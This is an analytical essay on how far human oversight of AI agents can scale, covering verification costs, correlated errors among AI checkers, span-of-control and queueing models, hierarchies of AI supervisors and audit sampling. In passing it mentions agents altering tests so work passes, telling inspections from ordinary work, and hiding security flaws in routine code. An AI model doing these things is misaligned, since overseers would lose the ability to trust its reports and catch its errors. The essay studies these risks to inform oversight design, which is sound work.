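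This is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. Compute is a fixed fraction of capital, and AI work grows in proportion to compute. Let capital's share, $\phi$, be one third and the share of measurable work, $\alpha$, be 0.7. When AI does nearly all the measurable work, output is proportional to capital raised to the power $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.7 = 0.8$. Scarce verification therefore slows the growth of output but does not cap it. If the people, their experience and the verifiable share stay the same, ten times as much capital gives about 6.3 times as much output before losses, and a hundred times as much gives about 40 times.

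Halving the verifiable share lowers output by only about 28%. Part of that drop comes from counting unverified work as worth nothing. In the first row of the second table, 14% of all AI work is unverified but still follows human intent, and the production function leaves it out. Adding it to measurable work would raise output by about 12%.

As shown above, a strict cap requires an elasticity of substitution below one. If the elasticity between human verification and measurable work were 0.5, their combined contribution could never exceed 3.3 times its starting level. Ten times as much capital would multiply output by about 4.2, and a hundred times as much would multiply it by about 10. Output would still rise slowly because capital also contributes directly in this function. It would stop rising only if capital were also a poor substitute for labor. Catalini and colleagues say they chose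 an elasticity of one to keep the model tractable, so their choice isn't evidence for or against a cap.

The harm from unverified work is a better reason to expect a ceiling, because it grows in direct proportion to AI work, while output grows only as the 0.8 power of capital. Suppose output starts at 1, harm starts at 10% of output, and neither alignment nor the verifiable share changes. After a tenfold rise in capital, output is 6.3 and harm is 1, so the net benefit has risen from 0.9 to 5.3. It keeps rising until capital has grown about 33,000-fold, when harm equals 80% of output. If harm starts at 40% of output, the net benefit peaks after only a 32-fold rise. The model therefore does limit the net benefit of AI, but how soon depends mainly on how much damage unverified work does, which the paper doesn't measure.

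In issue 447 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark takes the paper's warning seriously but doubts that its economic theory does much to support the argument. The calculations above justify his doubt where the cap is concerned. The theory is more useful for showing which numbers to measure.

Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, uses a different argument and gets closer to a real ceiling. His model describes scientific peer review. Researchers know the quality of their own work, but the journal editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive the submission is. When research takes a lot of effort to produce, weak researchers find it hard to imitate the ambitious work of strong ones, so scope helps the editor direct reviewers to the best papers. AI makes imitation easy. The editor can ask for even more ambitious work to distinguish strong researchers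 from weak ones, but larger papers also take longer to review.

Beyond a certain point, cheaper production no longer adds to verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor responds as well as possible. Reviewers then see less scientific value in reviewing and spend less time on it, which reduces verified knowledge further. If the editor can observe quality directly, however, cheaper production never lowers verified knowledge or the supply of reviewers. Even when verified knowledge falls, Achim finds the effect on total economic surplus ambiguous, because research also costs less to produce.

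Whether this applies to a company supervising its own agents depends on how much the company can learn from a quick look. It knows which model did the work and can test that model beforehand, so it starts with more information than Achim's editor. But its reviewers lose a shortcut if polished reports stop being a sign of careful work. Achim's remedies, better verification tools and more informative first screening, would help in both settings.

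### Whether AI checking AI makes things worse

Companies can also pay for AI verification, whose cost falls as compute grows. In the example, enough compute would bring the cost of checking every task below the budget, and the measured gap would disappear. Catalini and colleagues warn that this would create false confidence, because AI verifiers can share the mistakes of the AI they check. They represent this danger with a correlation penalty, $\kappa$, that multiplies drift sensitivity whenever AI does the verifying.

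The penalty has to apply to the gap in human verification, because multiplying a measured gap of zero would have no effect. When the human gap is 0.5 and people spend 20% of their time on oversight, alignment is 0.29 with a penalty of 1, 0.07 with a penalty of 5, and 0.04 with a penalty of 10. Catalini and colleagues assume a penalty far above 1 but don't estimate it, so the severity of the result depends on that assumption.

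It is also a strong assumption. People weren't verifying the tasks in the gap to begin with, so a penalty above 1 means that adding an AI checker is worse than having no checker. Correlated mistakes alone don't imply this. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs contain an error. A checker that fails independently and misses one error in five would leave errors in 1% of outputs. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses three in five would leave errors in 3%, which is still better than 5%. The checker does harm when a company uses it in place of a person who would have missed only one error in ten, or releases far more work because the checker approved it. Both are plausible, but they depend on how people respond to the checker.

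Measurements confirm that AI systems share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Using a checker from a different developer should therefore help, but the correlation is also higher among more accurate models, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. Using a different type of checker doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and two commercial systems made for grading tended to make mistakes in the same cases. Some of that overlap may come from the human grades used as the standard, since the human graders also disagreed with one another.

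Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on what is lost. Across ten AI judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for this, with $n$ judges and an average correlation $r$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

At a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 4.8 independent ones. Using more compute for additional votes therefore stops helping fairly soon. But several correlated judges are still better than one, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty far above 1. How well AI overseers supervise stronger systems is a separate question, which experiments address more directly.

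Shared mistakes are also hard to notice, because two models' agreement looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 openly available models from five families by having pairs of them judge the same claims. The study also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the written answers, and harder to detect.

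Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and where they fail together. The method works for mistakes that people can recognize once they look, so it depends on a supply of people who can recognize a correct answer.

### Where future reviewers come from

Like Gan, Catalini and colleagues expect this supply to shrink because AI takes over the junior work that teaches people to judge. In their equations, $T_w$ falls, experience stops building up and verification becomes more expensive. They call this the missing junior loop. They add that experts speed up the process, because each correction an expert makes becomes training data that helps AI take over more of the expert's field. Those corrections could also help train better AI checkers, but the core equations don't include this effect.

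Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models the same concern in more detail. People are novices for one period and experts for the next. Novices do routine tasks for experts at low wages and learn from the experts they meet. A novice's eventual skill equals the skill of the best expert they worked with or the quality of their own best idea, whichever is higher. When machines do the routine tasks instead, fewer novices meet experts. Novices have no savings to pay for training, and in the model the market automates more entry-level work than is good for society.

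The economy ends up in one of three conditions, depending on the cost of machines and the knowledge a society starts with. If machines are expensive, novices keep learning and growth is fastest. With moderate automation, some learning continues and growth is slower. With extensive automation, practical knowledge erodes until growth stops.

Ide also gives a formula for the growth lost each year, in percentage points:

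$$\Delta g = 100\,(1+g)\left[1 - \left(1 - a\,x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right]$$

Here $g$ is the original growth rate, $a$ is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, $x$ is the share of growth that comes from passing on knowledge, $\theta$ measures how much experts differ in skill, and $T$ is the number of years in each career stage. Ide sets $g$ to 2%, $x$ to 65%, $\theta$ to 0.5 and $T$ to 20. With these values, automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points. With 30% automated, output is around 7% higher after ten years than it would have been without automation, but almost 20% lower after a hundred years.

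Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope figures. They leave out new kinds of junior jobs and any help AI gives to innovation, and they are based on the assumption that all entry-level work teaches something. AI assistants could offset part of the loss by giving poorly trained experts access to knowledge they never acquired, though novices might then put less effort into learning. The figures also cover growth in the whole economy, so they measure the supply of reviewers only indirectly.

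They do suggest that lost training is a slow problem. In Gan's model, the delay arises because today's senior reviewers entered the profession years ago. Suppose entry falls permanently by 16% and a junior needs ten years to become a senior reviewer. The number of senior reviewers doesn't change for ten years. If about 3.3% of them leave each year, as in Gan's illustration, half the eventual decline takes about another 21 years. AI work can multiply many times over in the first ten years, so if coverage falls in that period, the missing juniors won't be the main reason. However, reviewers' skill could decline sooner than their numbers if today's experts also stop practicing. A shortage that develops over decades would also be slow to repair.

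People can also get practice outside ordinary work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes future capacity as the current expertise that remains plus what new practice and training add, and suggests replacing routine tasks with simulations, independent diagnosis and designed exercises. In medical education, simulation combined with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. It is less clear whether exercises can reproduce the full range of cases that come up in routine work, and someone has to pay for practice that people used to get while doing their jobs.

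Catalini favors the same remedy. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he advises young people to use AI to build things, release them, find out what is wrong and try again. That is good training for work with quick feedback, such as small software projects. It is harder to practice this way on tasks whose outcomes take years, which are the most expensive to verify in his model.

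### What hiring data can tell

If AI is removing junior work, employment data should show fewer young people in the occupations it affects most, and there is some sign of this. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This decline is relative to other groups, so the number of these young workers need not have fallen by 16%, or at all. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a negative estimate for young workers in US survey data through September 2026, although its size depends on the comparison.

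Company-level research provides a more direct link to AI. Gan reports that Hosseini and Lichtinger followed about 65 million American workers and identified companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their operations. Within six quarters, junior employment at those companies fell by about 9% relative to other companies, mainly because hiring slowed. The trend in senior employment did not change. But companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring.

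Several other causes could explain at least part of the decline:

- Higher interest rates also reduce hiring. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found a 12.4% decline among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.
- Some of the decline began too early. The effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured partly predates generative AI, and it shrinks when researchers account for education. In a later note, they reply that the decline becomes statistically visible in 2024 once they adjust for differences between firms, and that exposed occupations don't appear to be more sensitive to interest rates.
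- Jobs exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. Gan cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, often to nothing distinguishable from zero, once they account for remote work.
- Employers may simply be hiring fewer people of every age. Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

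Evidence from other countries is no clearer. In Denmark, the decline in young workers' employment isn't concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use, which is evidence against AI being the main cause there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study that found slower hiring, especially for junior positions, at firms with high AI exposure. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that job advertisements in South Korea's IT sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that entry-level positions made up only 4.4% of them. It also notes that it is hard to show AI caused the fall in junior hiring.

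AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some companies, but these data can't establish by how much. They are even weaker evidence about oversight, because employment is only a rough guide to learning. A company could hire fewer juniors and train them better, or keep hiring them and have them approve AI output they don't understand. Gan's prediction that people's ability to judge work will decline can't be tested with data that end in 2025, because too few of the affected workers have reached senior positions.

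Peer review provides evidence about reviewers who are already trained. In data Achim cites from a large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so the number accepted did not fall. At ICLR, a major machine learning conference, Gan finds that reviews have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. However, the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgments.

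## Models of how many agents one person can supervise

How much oversight a person can supply depends partly on how many agents they can handle at once. Management researchers call this number the span of control. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers began to study how one person could direct several robots, and they worked out a simple formula for it.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the name fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. A robot left alone works acceptably for a while, until it gets stuck or strays from its goal. The person then spends some time putting it right. Applied to agents, the formula is

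$$\text{span} = 1 + \frac{\text{unattended running time}}{\text{attention time}}$$

Suppose an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. During those 30 minutes the supervisor can attend to six other agents, so one person can supervise seven. For one person to supervise 21, each agent would have to run reliably for 100 minutes, which is 70 minutes longer, or need only 1.5 minutes of attention, which is 3.5 minutes less.

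The two times are related. A robot that takes instructions in formal logic might run longer, but writing the instructions could take the supervisor more time than the longer run saves. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that attention time rises with the number of robots, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

They also point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly. Conversely, agents that get faster need help sooner. If the agents in the example work three times as fast and still need help after the same amount of work, they run unattended for only 10 minutes, and the span falls from 7 to 3. Output stays the same, because two agents running at triple speed do as much as six at the old speed. The number of agents per person is therefore a poor measure of oversight capacity unless we also know how much work each agent does between interventions.

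### Queues and unnoticed problems

A span of 7 is possible only if each agent needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. In practice, several may need help at once, and all but one have to wait. The table below uses a standard queueing calculation in which each agent runs for an average of 30 minutes, then stops until the supervisor has given it an average of 5 minutes of attention. Both times vary randomly, with exponential distributions.

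| Agents | Share of supervisor's time in use | Average wait for attention | Agents running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 4 minutes | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 8 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 17 minutes | 5.7 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 65 minutes | 6.0 |

With perfect timing, six of seven agents would be running at any moment, but with random timing the average is only 4.9. Going from 10 agents to 20 adds almost nothing to the number running, because the extra agents wait in the queue. The supervisor also needs some slack, since studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the span in this example is 5.

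Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

$$\text{span} = 1 + \frac{\text{unattended running time}}{\text{attention time} + \text{waiting time}}$$

In a test of the model, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones and had to change the drones' missions when conditions changed. Including waiting time lowered the model's estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%. Queues caused some of the waiting, but most of it (63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones) happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention.

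More automation didn't remove this delay. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and they may not carry over to other kinds of work.

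An AI agent waiting in a queue has stopped, so the shortage of attention slows the work, while one with an unnoticed problem continues unchecked. If the problems in the earlier example go unnoticed for an average of 10 minutes, the formula gives a span of 3 instead of 7. A supervisor who doesn't know about the problems would have no reason to reduce the number of agents.

How long a supervisor leaves an agent alone also depends on how long the supervisor thinks it can run unattended. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates this estimate from the time a robot can actually run by itself. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and actual fan-out fell further below its potential as the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability grew. A supervisor who checks the 30-minute agents every 15 minutes has a span of only 4. One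 who leaves them for an hour appears to have a span of 13, but each agent spends half its running time below the acceptable standard.

Better scheduling can recover some of the time lost in queues. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can answer one question at a time. An agent can ask the person, search existing records, or work on parts of its task that don't need the missing information. Searching spares the person an interruption but is less likely to succeed after each failure. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two.

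An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so no method that scores each agent separately is always optimal. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The simulations assume that answers are always correct and that the system knows how likely it is to find information by itself. This kind of coordination uses a person's attention better, but the person still answers one question at a time.

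### Human effort that grows with the work

Fan-out describes one supervisor at one moment. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang asks how total human effort changes as the amount of work grows, and concludes that it stays proportional to the work. The model treats a task as a series of $E$ small decisions. Some are routine, and the agent can infer what the person wants. Others are novel, and the person has to specify the answer. People also check output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces. Total human effort is

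$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $\nu$ is the share of decisions that are novel, and the other three terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents make these numbers smaller, but doubling the work still doubles the human effort.

Elapsed time grows more slowly, because several people can share the work. With $n$ people and a human effort of $c$ per decision, Liang writes the time to finish as

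$$T(n) = \frac{cE}{n} + (\beta + \gamma\tau)\,n$$

The first term falls as the team grows, and the second rises because people have to coordinate with one another ($\beta$) and combine what their agents produce ($\gamma\tau$, where $\tau$ is how much faster a person works with agents). At the best team size, elapsed time grows with the square root of $E$. In Liang's example with the strongest agents, 18 people finish a task of 5,000 decisions in 55 units of time. A task four times as large takes 37 people 110 units of time, which is twice the elapsed time and about four times the total human effort.

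The result depends on the assumption that a constant share of decisions is novel however large the task, and that each novel decision takes a person about the same effort. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is "assumed into the model". The paper's simulations reproduce it, but they contain the same assumption, so they aren't independent evidence.

Liang thinks the assumption would most likely fail if agents could learn during a task. Suppose the first decision is novel, the second has a one-in-two chance of being novel, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would then contain about 7.5 novel ones on average, and a task of 10,000 only about 9.8. The effort of specifying what is wanted would therefore hardly grow, but the effort of checking would still grow with output unless tests or proofs could do it automatically.

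Even without learning of this kind, agents that improve from year to year can offset growth in the work, because more reliable agents need fewer checks for the same amount of work. Liang calculates how often a person must check an agent for it to have at least an 80% chance of making no errors between checks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right needs a check every 22 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right needs a check every 223 steps. Human effort could therefore stay roughly constant through a tenfold increase in work if the error rate fell tenfold over the same period. If AI work triples every year, the error rate would have to fall tenfold about every two years.

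### Whether spans have a ceiling

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks how far AI tools can widen a manager's span. Each worker takes up a share $c$ of the manager's time, so the largest possible span is $1/c$. AI reduces that share:

$$c(K) = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1 + \gamma K}$$

Here $c_0$ is the share without AI, $K$ is the company's stock of AI for coordinating work, $\gamma$ is how effectively that AI saves time, and $f$ is the share that no amount of AI can remove. The table uses Farach's illustrative values, with $c_0 = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1$.

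| Stock of AI | Span if each worker needs at least 6% of the manager's time | Span if there is no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 36.7 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 337 |
| Growing without limit | Approaches 16.7 | Grows without limit |

A minimum of 6% is about half an hour of an eight-hour day, and it alone determines the ceiling. In the fan-out formula, a minimum means that unattended running time can't keep growing relative to attention time.

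Farach's minimum holds for consequential decisions when people can't easily test the alternatives first. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine items, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story. When alternatives are easy to test, more compute can replace human judgment. An agent could build three versions of a web page and keep the one that visitors prefer, but it couldn't test deleting a customer's database by doing it.

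The ceiling also exists only if the minimum applies to every worker. A duty that takes the same time however many workers there are, such as approving one set of rules for all of them, doesn't by itself limit the span. And if a company can hire more managers, the minimum adds to the cost of each worker instead of limiting the company's size.

Farach assumes these minimums and doesn't measure them. The model also describes people who manage people, and Farach says that applying it to AI agents needs a separate test. Such a test could check whether the time managers spend reviewing each subordinate's major decisions persists as routine work is automated. If that minimum falls, researchers would have to determine whether agents need fewer consequential decisions from people or companies are letting agents make those decisions alone. The measured span rises in both cases, but in the second, people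 no longer review decisions they used to review.

### Passing hard cases up a hierarchy

Organizations that outgrow one supervisor add levels of supervision. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why this can be efficient. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the unusual ones to specialists. The specialists then use their scarce knowledge only on the cases that need it.

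If each supervisor oversees 10 agents or 10 lower-level supervisors, six levels of supervisors can cover a million agents under one person. The lowest level has 100,000 supervisors, the next has 10,000, and so on up to one. If all the supervisors are people, the hierarchy needs 111,111 of them, or one for every nine agents, and tripling the number of agents would take about three times as many. Adding levels lets one person be in charge of a very large workforce, but it doesn't reduce the human effort that each agent requires.

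The share of cases that each level passes upward determines how many reach the top. Suppose a hierarchy has six levels of supervisors, each supervisor oversees ten agents or lower-level supervisors, and each agent produces one difficult case a day. If every level passes on 10% of its cases, every supervisor receives 10 a day. If every level passes on 20%, the load doubles with each step up, and the person at the top receives 320 a day, which would take almost 27 hours at 5 minutes each. A small increase in the share passed upward can therefore overwhelm the top of a hierarchy while the caseload at the lowest level stays the same.

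*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's model to AI that makes convincing mistakes, which only people who know the subject can catch. As AI improves, the number of human workers per expert first falls and later rises. When AI takes over routine tasks, the company needs fewer workers at first, but about as many hard cases still reach the experts. Later, the company hires more knowledgeable workers to validate AI output, so fewer cases reach the experts and each expert can support more workers. When AI assists workers instead, the company can hire less knowledgeable ones, who at first refer more cases to experts.

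Xu and colleagues conclude that companies that remove senior staff early risk a bottleneck in the work that needs experts. They define span as a number of people, not agents, so it doesn't measure how many agents an expert can oversee. Their work does suggest that spans may widen only after a period of greater demand for experienced reviewers.

### Losing control between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that subordinates carry out only part of what their superiors intend, so control weakens with each level of hierarchy, and this loss eventually limits a firm's size. If each level carries out 95% of what the level above intends, 74% of the original intent remains after six levels. At 99% per level, 94% remains, and at 90%, 53% remains. Wider spans reduce the loss because they require fewer levels. With spans of 100, three levels cover a million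 agents, and 86% of the intent remains at 95% per level.

The percentages are only illustrative, since intent has no unit of measurement, and some kinds of intent pass down a hierarchy with less loss than others. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people worked showed almost no consistency between levels. If AI hierarchies behave similarly, a target such as "all tests must pass" would reach the agents at the bottom more reliably than a rule against altering the tests.

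In later economic models, the limit on firm size also depends on whether workers know when a supervisor is watching. If they can't tell, occasional checks keep them working, and the number of levels of management doesn't limit the firm's size. The same could hold for AI agents, but only if they can't tell an inspection from ordinary work.

### When the middle levels are AI systems

A company could fill every level but the top with AI systems. In the example, one person would then oversee a million agents through 111,110 AI supervisors. If each supervisor used about as much compute as an agent, supervision would add about 11% to the cost of running the workforce. Overseeing ten times as many agents would take one more level of AI supervisors but no more people. Oversight could therefore grow as fast as AI work if the AI supervisors are good enough.

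Some reasons human hierarchies lose control may not apply to AI hierarchies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) observes that people communicate slowly and most dislike work, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers could, in principle, design them not to shirk. An AI hierarchy could also send the top person's exact words to every agent, so nothing would get lost in retelling, though each agent would still have to interpret those words.

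Hadfield and Koh also raise the problem of correlated mistakes, which affects instructions and checks differently. If every level misunderstands the same 5% of instructions, the loss doesn't compound, and 95% of intent survives six levels. But suppose each level's check would catch half of all errors on its own. Six checks leave fewer than 2% of errors undetected if the levels fail independently, but half if they all miss the same errors, which is no better than one check. An AI hierarchy could therefore transmit instructions better than a human one but be much worse at catching errors.

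The AI supervisors may also need to be more capable than the agents below them. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had one model plan software repairs and review patches while another explored the code and wrote the patches. A strong manager with a weak worker solved 62% of 200 tasks, compared with 60% for the strong model alone and 51% for the weak model alone. The strong model processed about 6,600 tokens (pieces of text) per task as a manager and about 30,000 when working alone, so the same number of tokens would cover more than four times as many tasks if it only managed.

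Most of the gain came from planning rather than checking. When the strong model only reviewed finished work and sent back comments, the pair solved 53%, just two percentage points more than the weak model alone. This is discouraging for hierarchies in which AI supervisors mainly review. Liu also found that a weak manager with a weak worker did slightly worse than the weak worker alone, at 42% against 44%, but that is a difference of one task out of 50. The experiment had a single level of management and measured whether repairs worked, so it provides little evidence about long chains or misaligned behavior.

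*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) derives conditions under which AI leads to fewer levels of hierarchy and wider spans of control. The main condition is that a company can remove a level without raising its costs, including the cost of risk. The model leaves out how difficult cases are escalated, so we can't use it to tell whether the remaining people could handle them.

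*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that AI systems that monitor other agents face the same risks as those agents, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. If a monitor sends every doubtful case to a person, cases will again queue for human review at the top of the hierarchy.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe the same tension from the agents' side. If agents carry out any request their safety rules don't forbid, a small misunderstanding may pass from one agent to the next, and the longer the chain, the further it spreads before anyone questions it. They propose that agents recognize ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person to verify them. Answering these queries takes up human attention, so agents that ask more readily lose less of the original intent but reduce the number of agents a person can supervise.

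We don't yet know how many agents one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many an expert can oversee "without excessive fatigue, and with an acceptably low error rate". Research on human organizations suggests that the number will vary with the goal, the field and the balance between cost and reliability. It will also depend on how capable the agents and their overseers are, so a number measured for one generation of models may not hold for the next. The formulas show which quantities to measure, but the number of agents a person supervised is informative about oversight only if it is reported with the share of errors that person missed.

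## How much work must be checked and what a check costs

A supervisor can oversee more agents if their work is easy to check, or if checking a small part of it is enough. How easy the work is to check depends mainly on the kind of task, and how much of it must be checked depends on what the supervisor needs to find out.

### Producing work and checking it

Some work is far easier to check than to produce. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in the program's formal language. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it takes computer time and almost no human time. Good automatic tests can check software in a similar way, but less reliably, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests don't cover.

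A person still has to decide whether the theorem or the test states the right thing. If a company wants a program that sorts lists, an agent might supply a machine-checked proof that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that theorem, so the theorem must also state that the output contains exactly the items in the input. Reading such a statement takes much less time than reading a long proof, and the same statement can be reused for every later version of the program. For most work, though, nobody knows how to write down everything that matters.

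Open-ended analysis is much harder to check. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026), checking a scientific paper involves finding the claims and the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and judging whether the methods suit the question and the evidence supports the claims. An expert can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty from the abstract and a figure. But checking whether its claims hold means retracing most of the argument, which can take nearly as much expertise as making it.

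Every new reader also has to retrace the argument. Ma therefore proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions that lets a reviewer check one link at a time. This could reduce the review load, but so far it exists only as a prototype. If an AI system writes the blueprint, someone also has to check that it matches the work.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, partly because a better checker still has to examine every paper. That argument is weak for a company checking its own agents' work, because the agents also have to produce every piece of work and the company can run many checkers at once. Ma has stronger evidence from recent benchmarks, in which automated checkers found too few of the serious errors in manuscripts to be useful as a filter, though newer models may do better.

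Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without an AI system's answers. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with the AI's answers, while the AI got 14 right by itself. Huang and colleagues infer from the recorded times that checking the AI took about 62% as long as reading a case from scratch and caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. These figures come from one clinician and differ by only a few cases, so they are only an illustration, but they show that a check can be slow and still miss most errors.

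How thorough a check should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, point out that a bug in a prototype wastes an afternoon, whereas a false research claim can mislead a whole field. In the AI-assisted research they describe, agents search the literature, write code and draft text, while people remain responsible for quality control.

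### What a random sample can establish

An organization can estimate how often its agents fail by checking a sample of their work. Accountants have long checked invoices and payments this way. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, requires a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level.

If a share $p$ of tasks contains a fault, the chance that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

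$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ random checks find no fault, the fault rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, reviewers need 3,000 clean checks, whether there are a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million. At 30 minutes each, the checks take 1,500 hours, which one reviewer could manage in a year.

Reviewers will often need more than 3,000 checks. If the true fault rate is 1 in 2,000, 3,000 checks have only a 22% chance of finding no faults, and a single fault in the sample raises the number required to about 4,700. Reviewers also miss faults in the work they check, which auditors treat as a separate risk that a larger sample doesn't remove. If reviewers recognize only half the faults, the bound becomes $6/n$ and they need twice as many checks. They can estimate the share they recognize by planting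 known errors.

Showing that the number of faults is below a fixed limit takes many more checks than showing that the fault rate is. To show that fewer than 100 of $N$ tasks are faulty, reviewers must show that the rate is below $100/N$, which takes $3N/100$ checks, or 3% of the tasks.

| Tasks | Checks to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Faults that rate would still allow | Checks to show fewer than 100 faults |
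|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3 million |

A constant rate of ordinary mistakes may be acceptable, because the benefits of the work grow along with the number of mistakes. But if the aim is to keep total harm below a fixed amount, as in the model by Catalini, Hui and Wu, checking has to grow as fast as the work.

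Sampling is least useful against a single catastrophic act. If one task in 100 million is catastrophic, a sample of 3,000 has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including it. For a 95% chance of including it, reviewers would have to check 95% of the tasks.

Auditors respond to unequal stakes by dividing items into groups and putting more effort into the most valuable ones. In an example from the Irish standard, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. A company could similarly check every large payment and every deletion of customer data, and sample everything else. If such actions make up 0.1% of 100 million tasks, that means 100,000 checks, far fewer than 3 million, though the number still grows with the volume of work. This approach works only if the company can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. A security flaw that an agent hides in routine code would fall in the group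 that reviewers only sample.

### Copies of one model

One audit of an AI model can cover every copy, because the copies share what training produced, whereas an employer can't learn much about a million employees by examining one of them. A 10,000-hour audit amounts to 36 seconds per agent-workday when spread over a million agent-workdays, and about a third of a second over 100 million.

The drawback is that all copies of a model share the same faults. If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of misreading an unfamiliar kind of invoice, on average 10 of them will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of a model all read it the same way, the average can still be 10, but only because there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. The rest of the time, none do.

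A random sample gives a valid bound on the error rate of the work it came from, whatever caused the errors. It is a much weaker guide to next month's work, because a new kind of invoice might make every AI copy fail at once. If last month's work included no such invoices, even 3,000 clean checks provide no direct evidence about them. Human workers' errors are usually more independent, so their error rate last month is a better guide to next month's.

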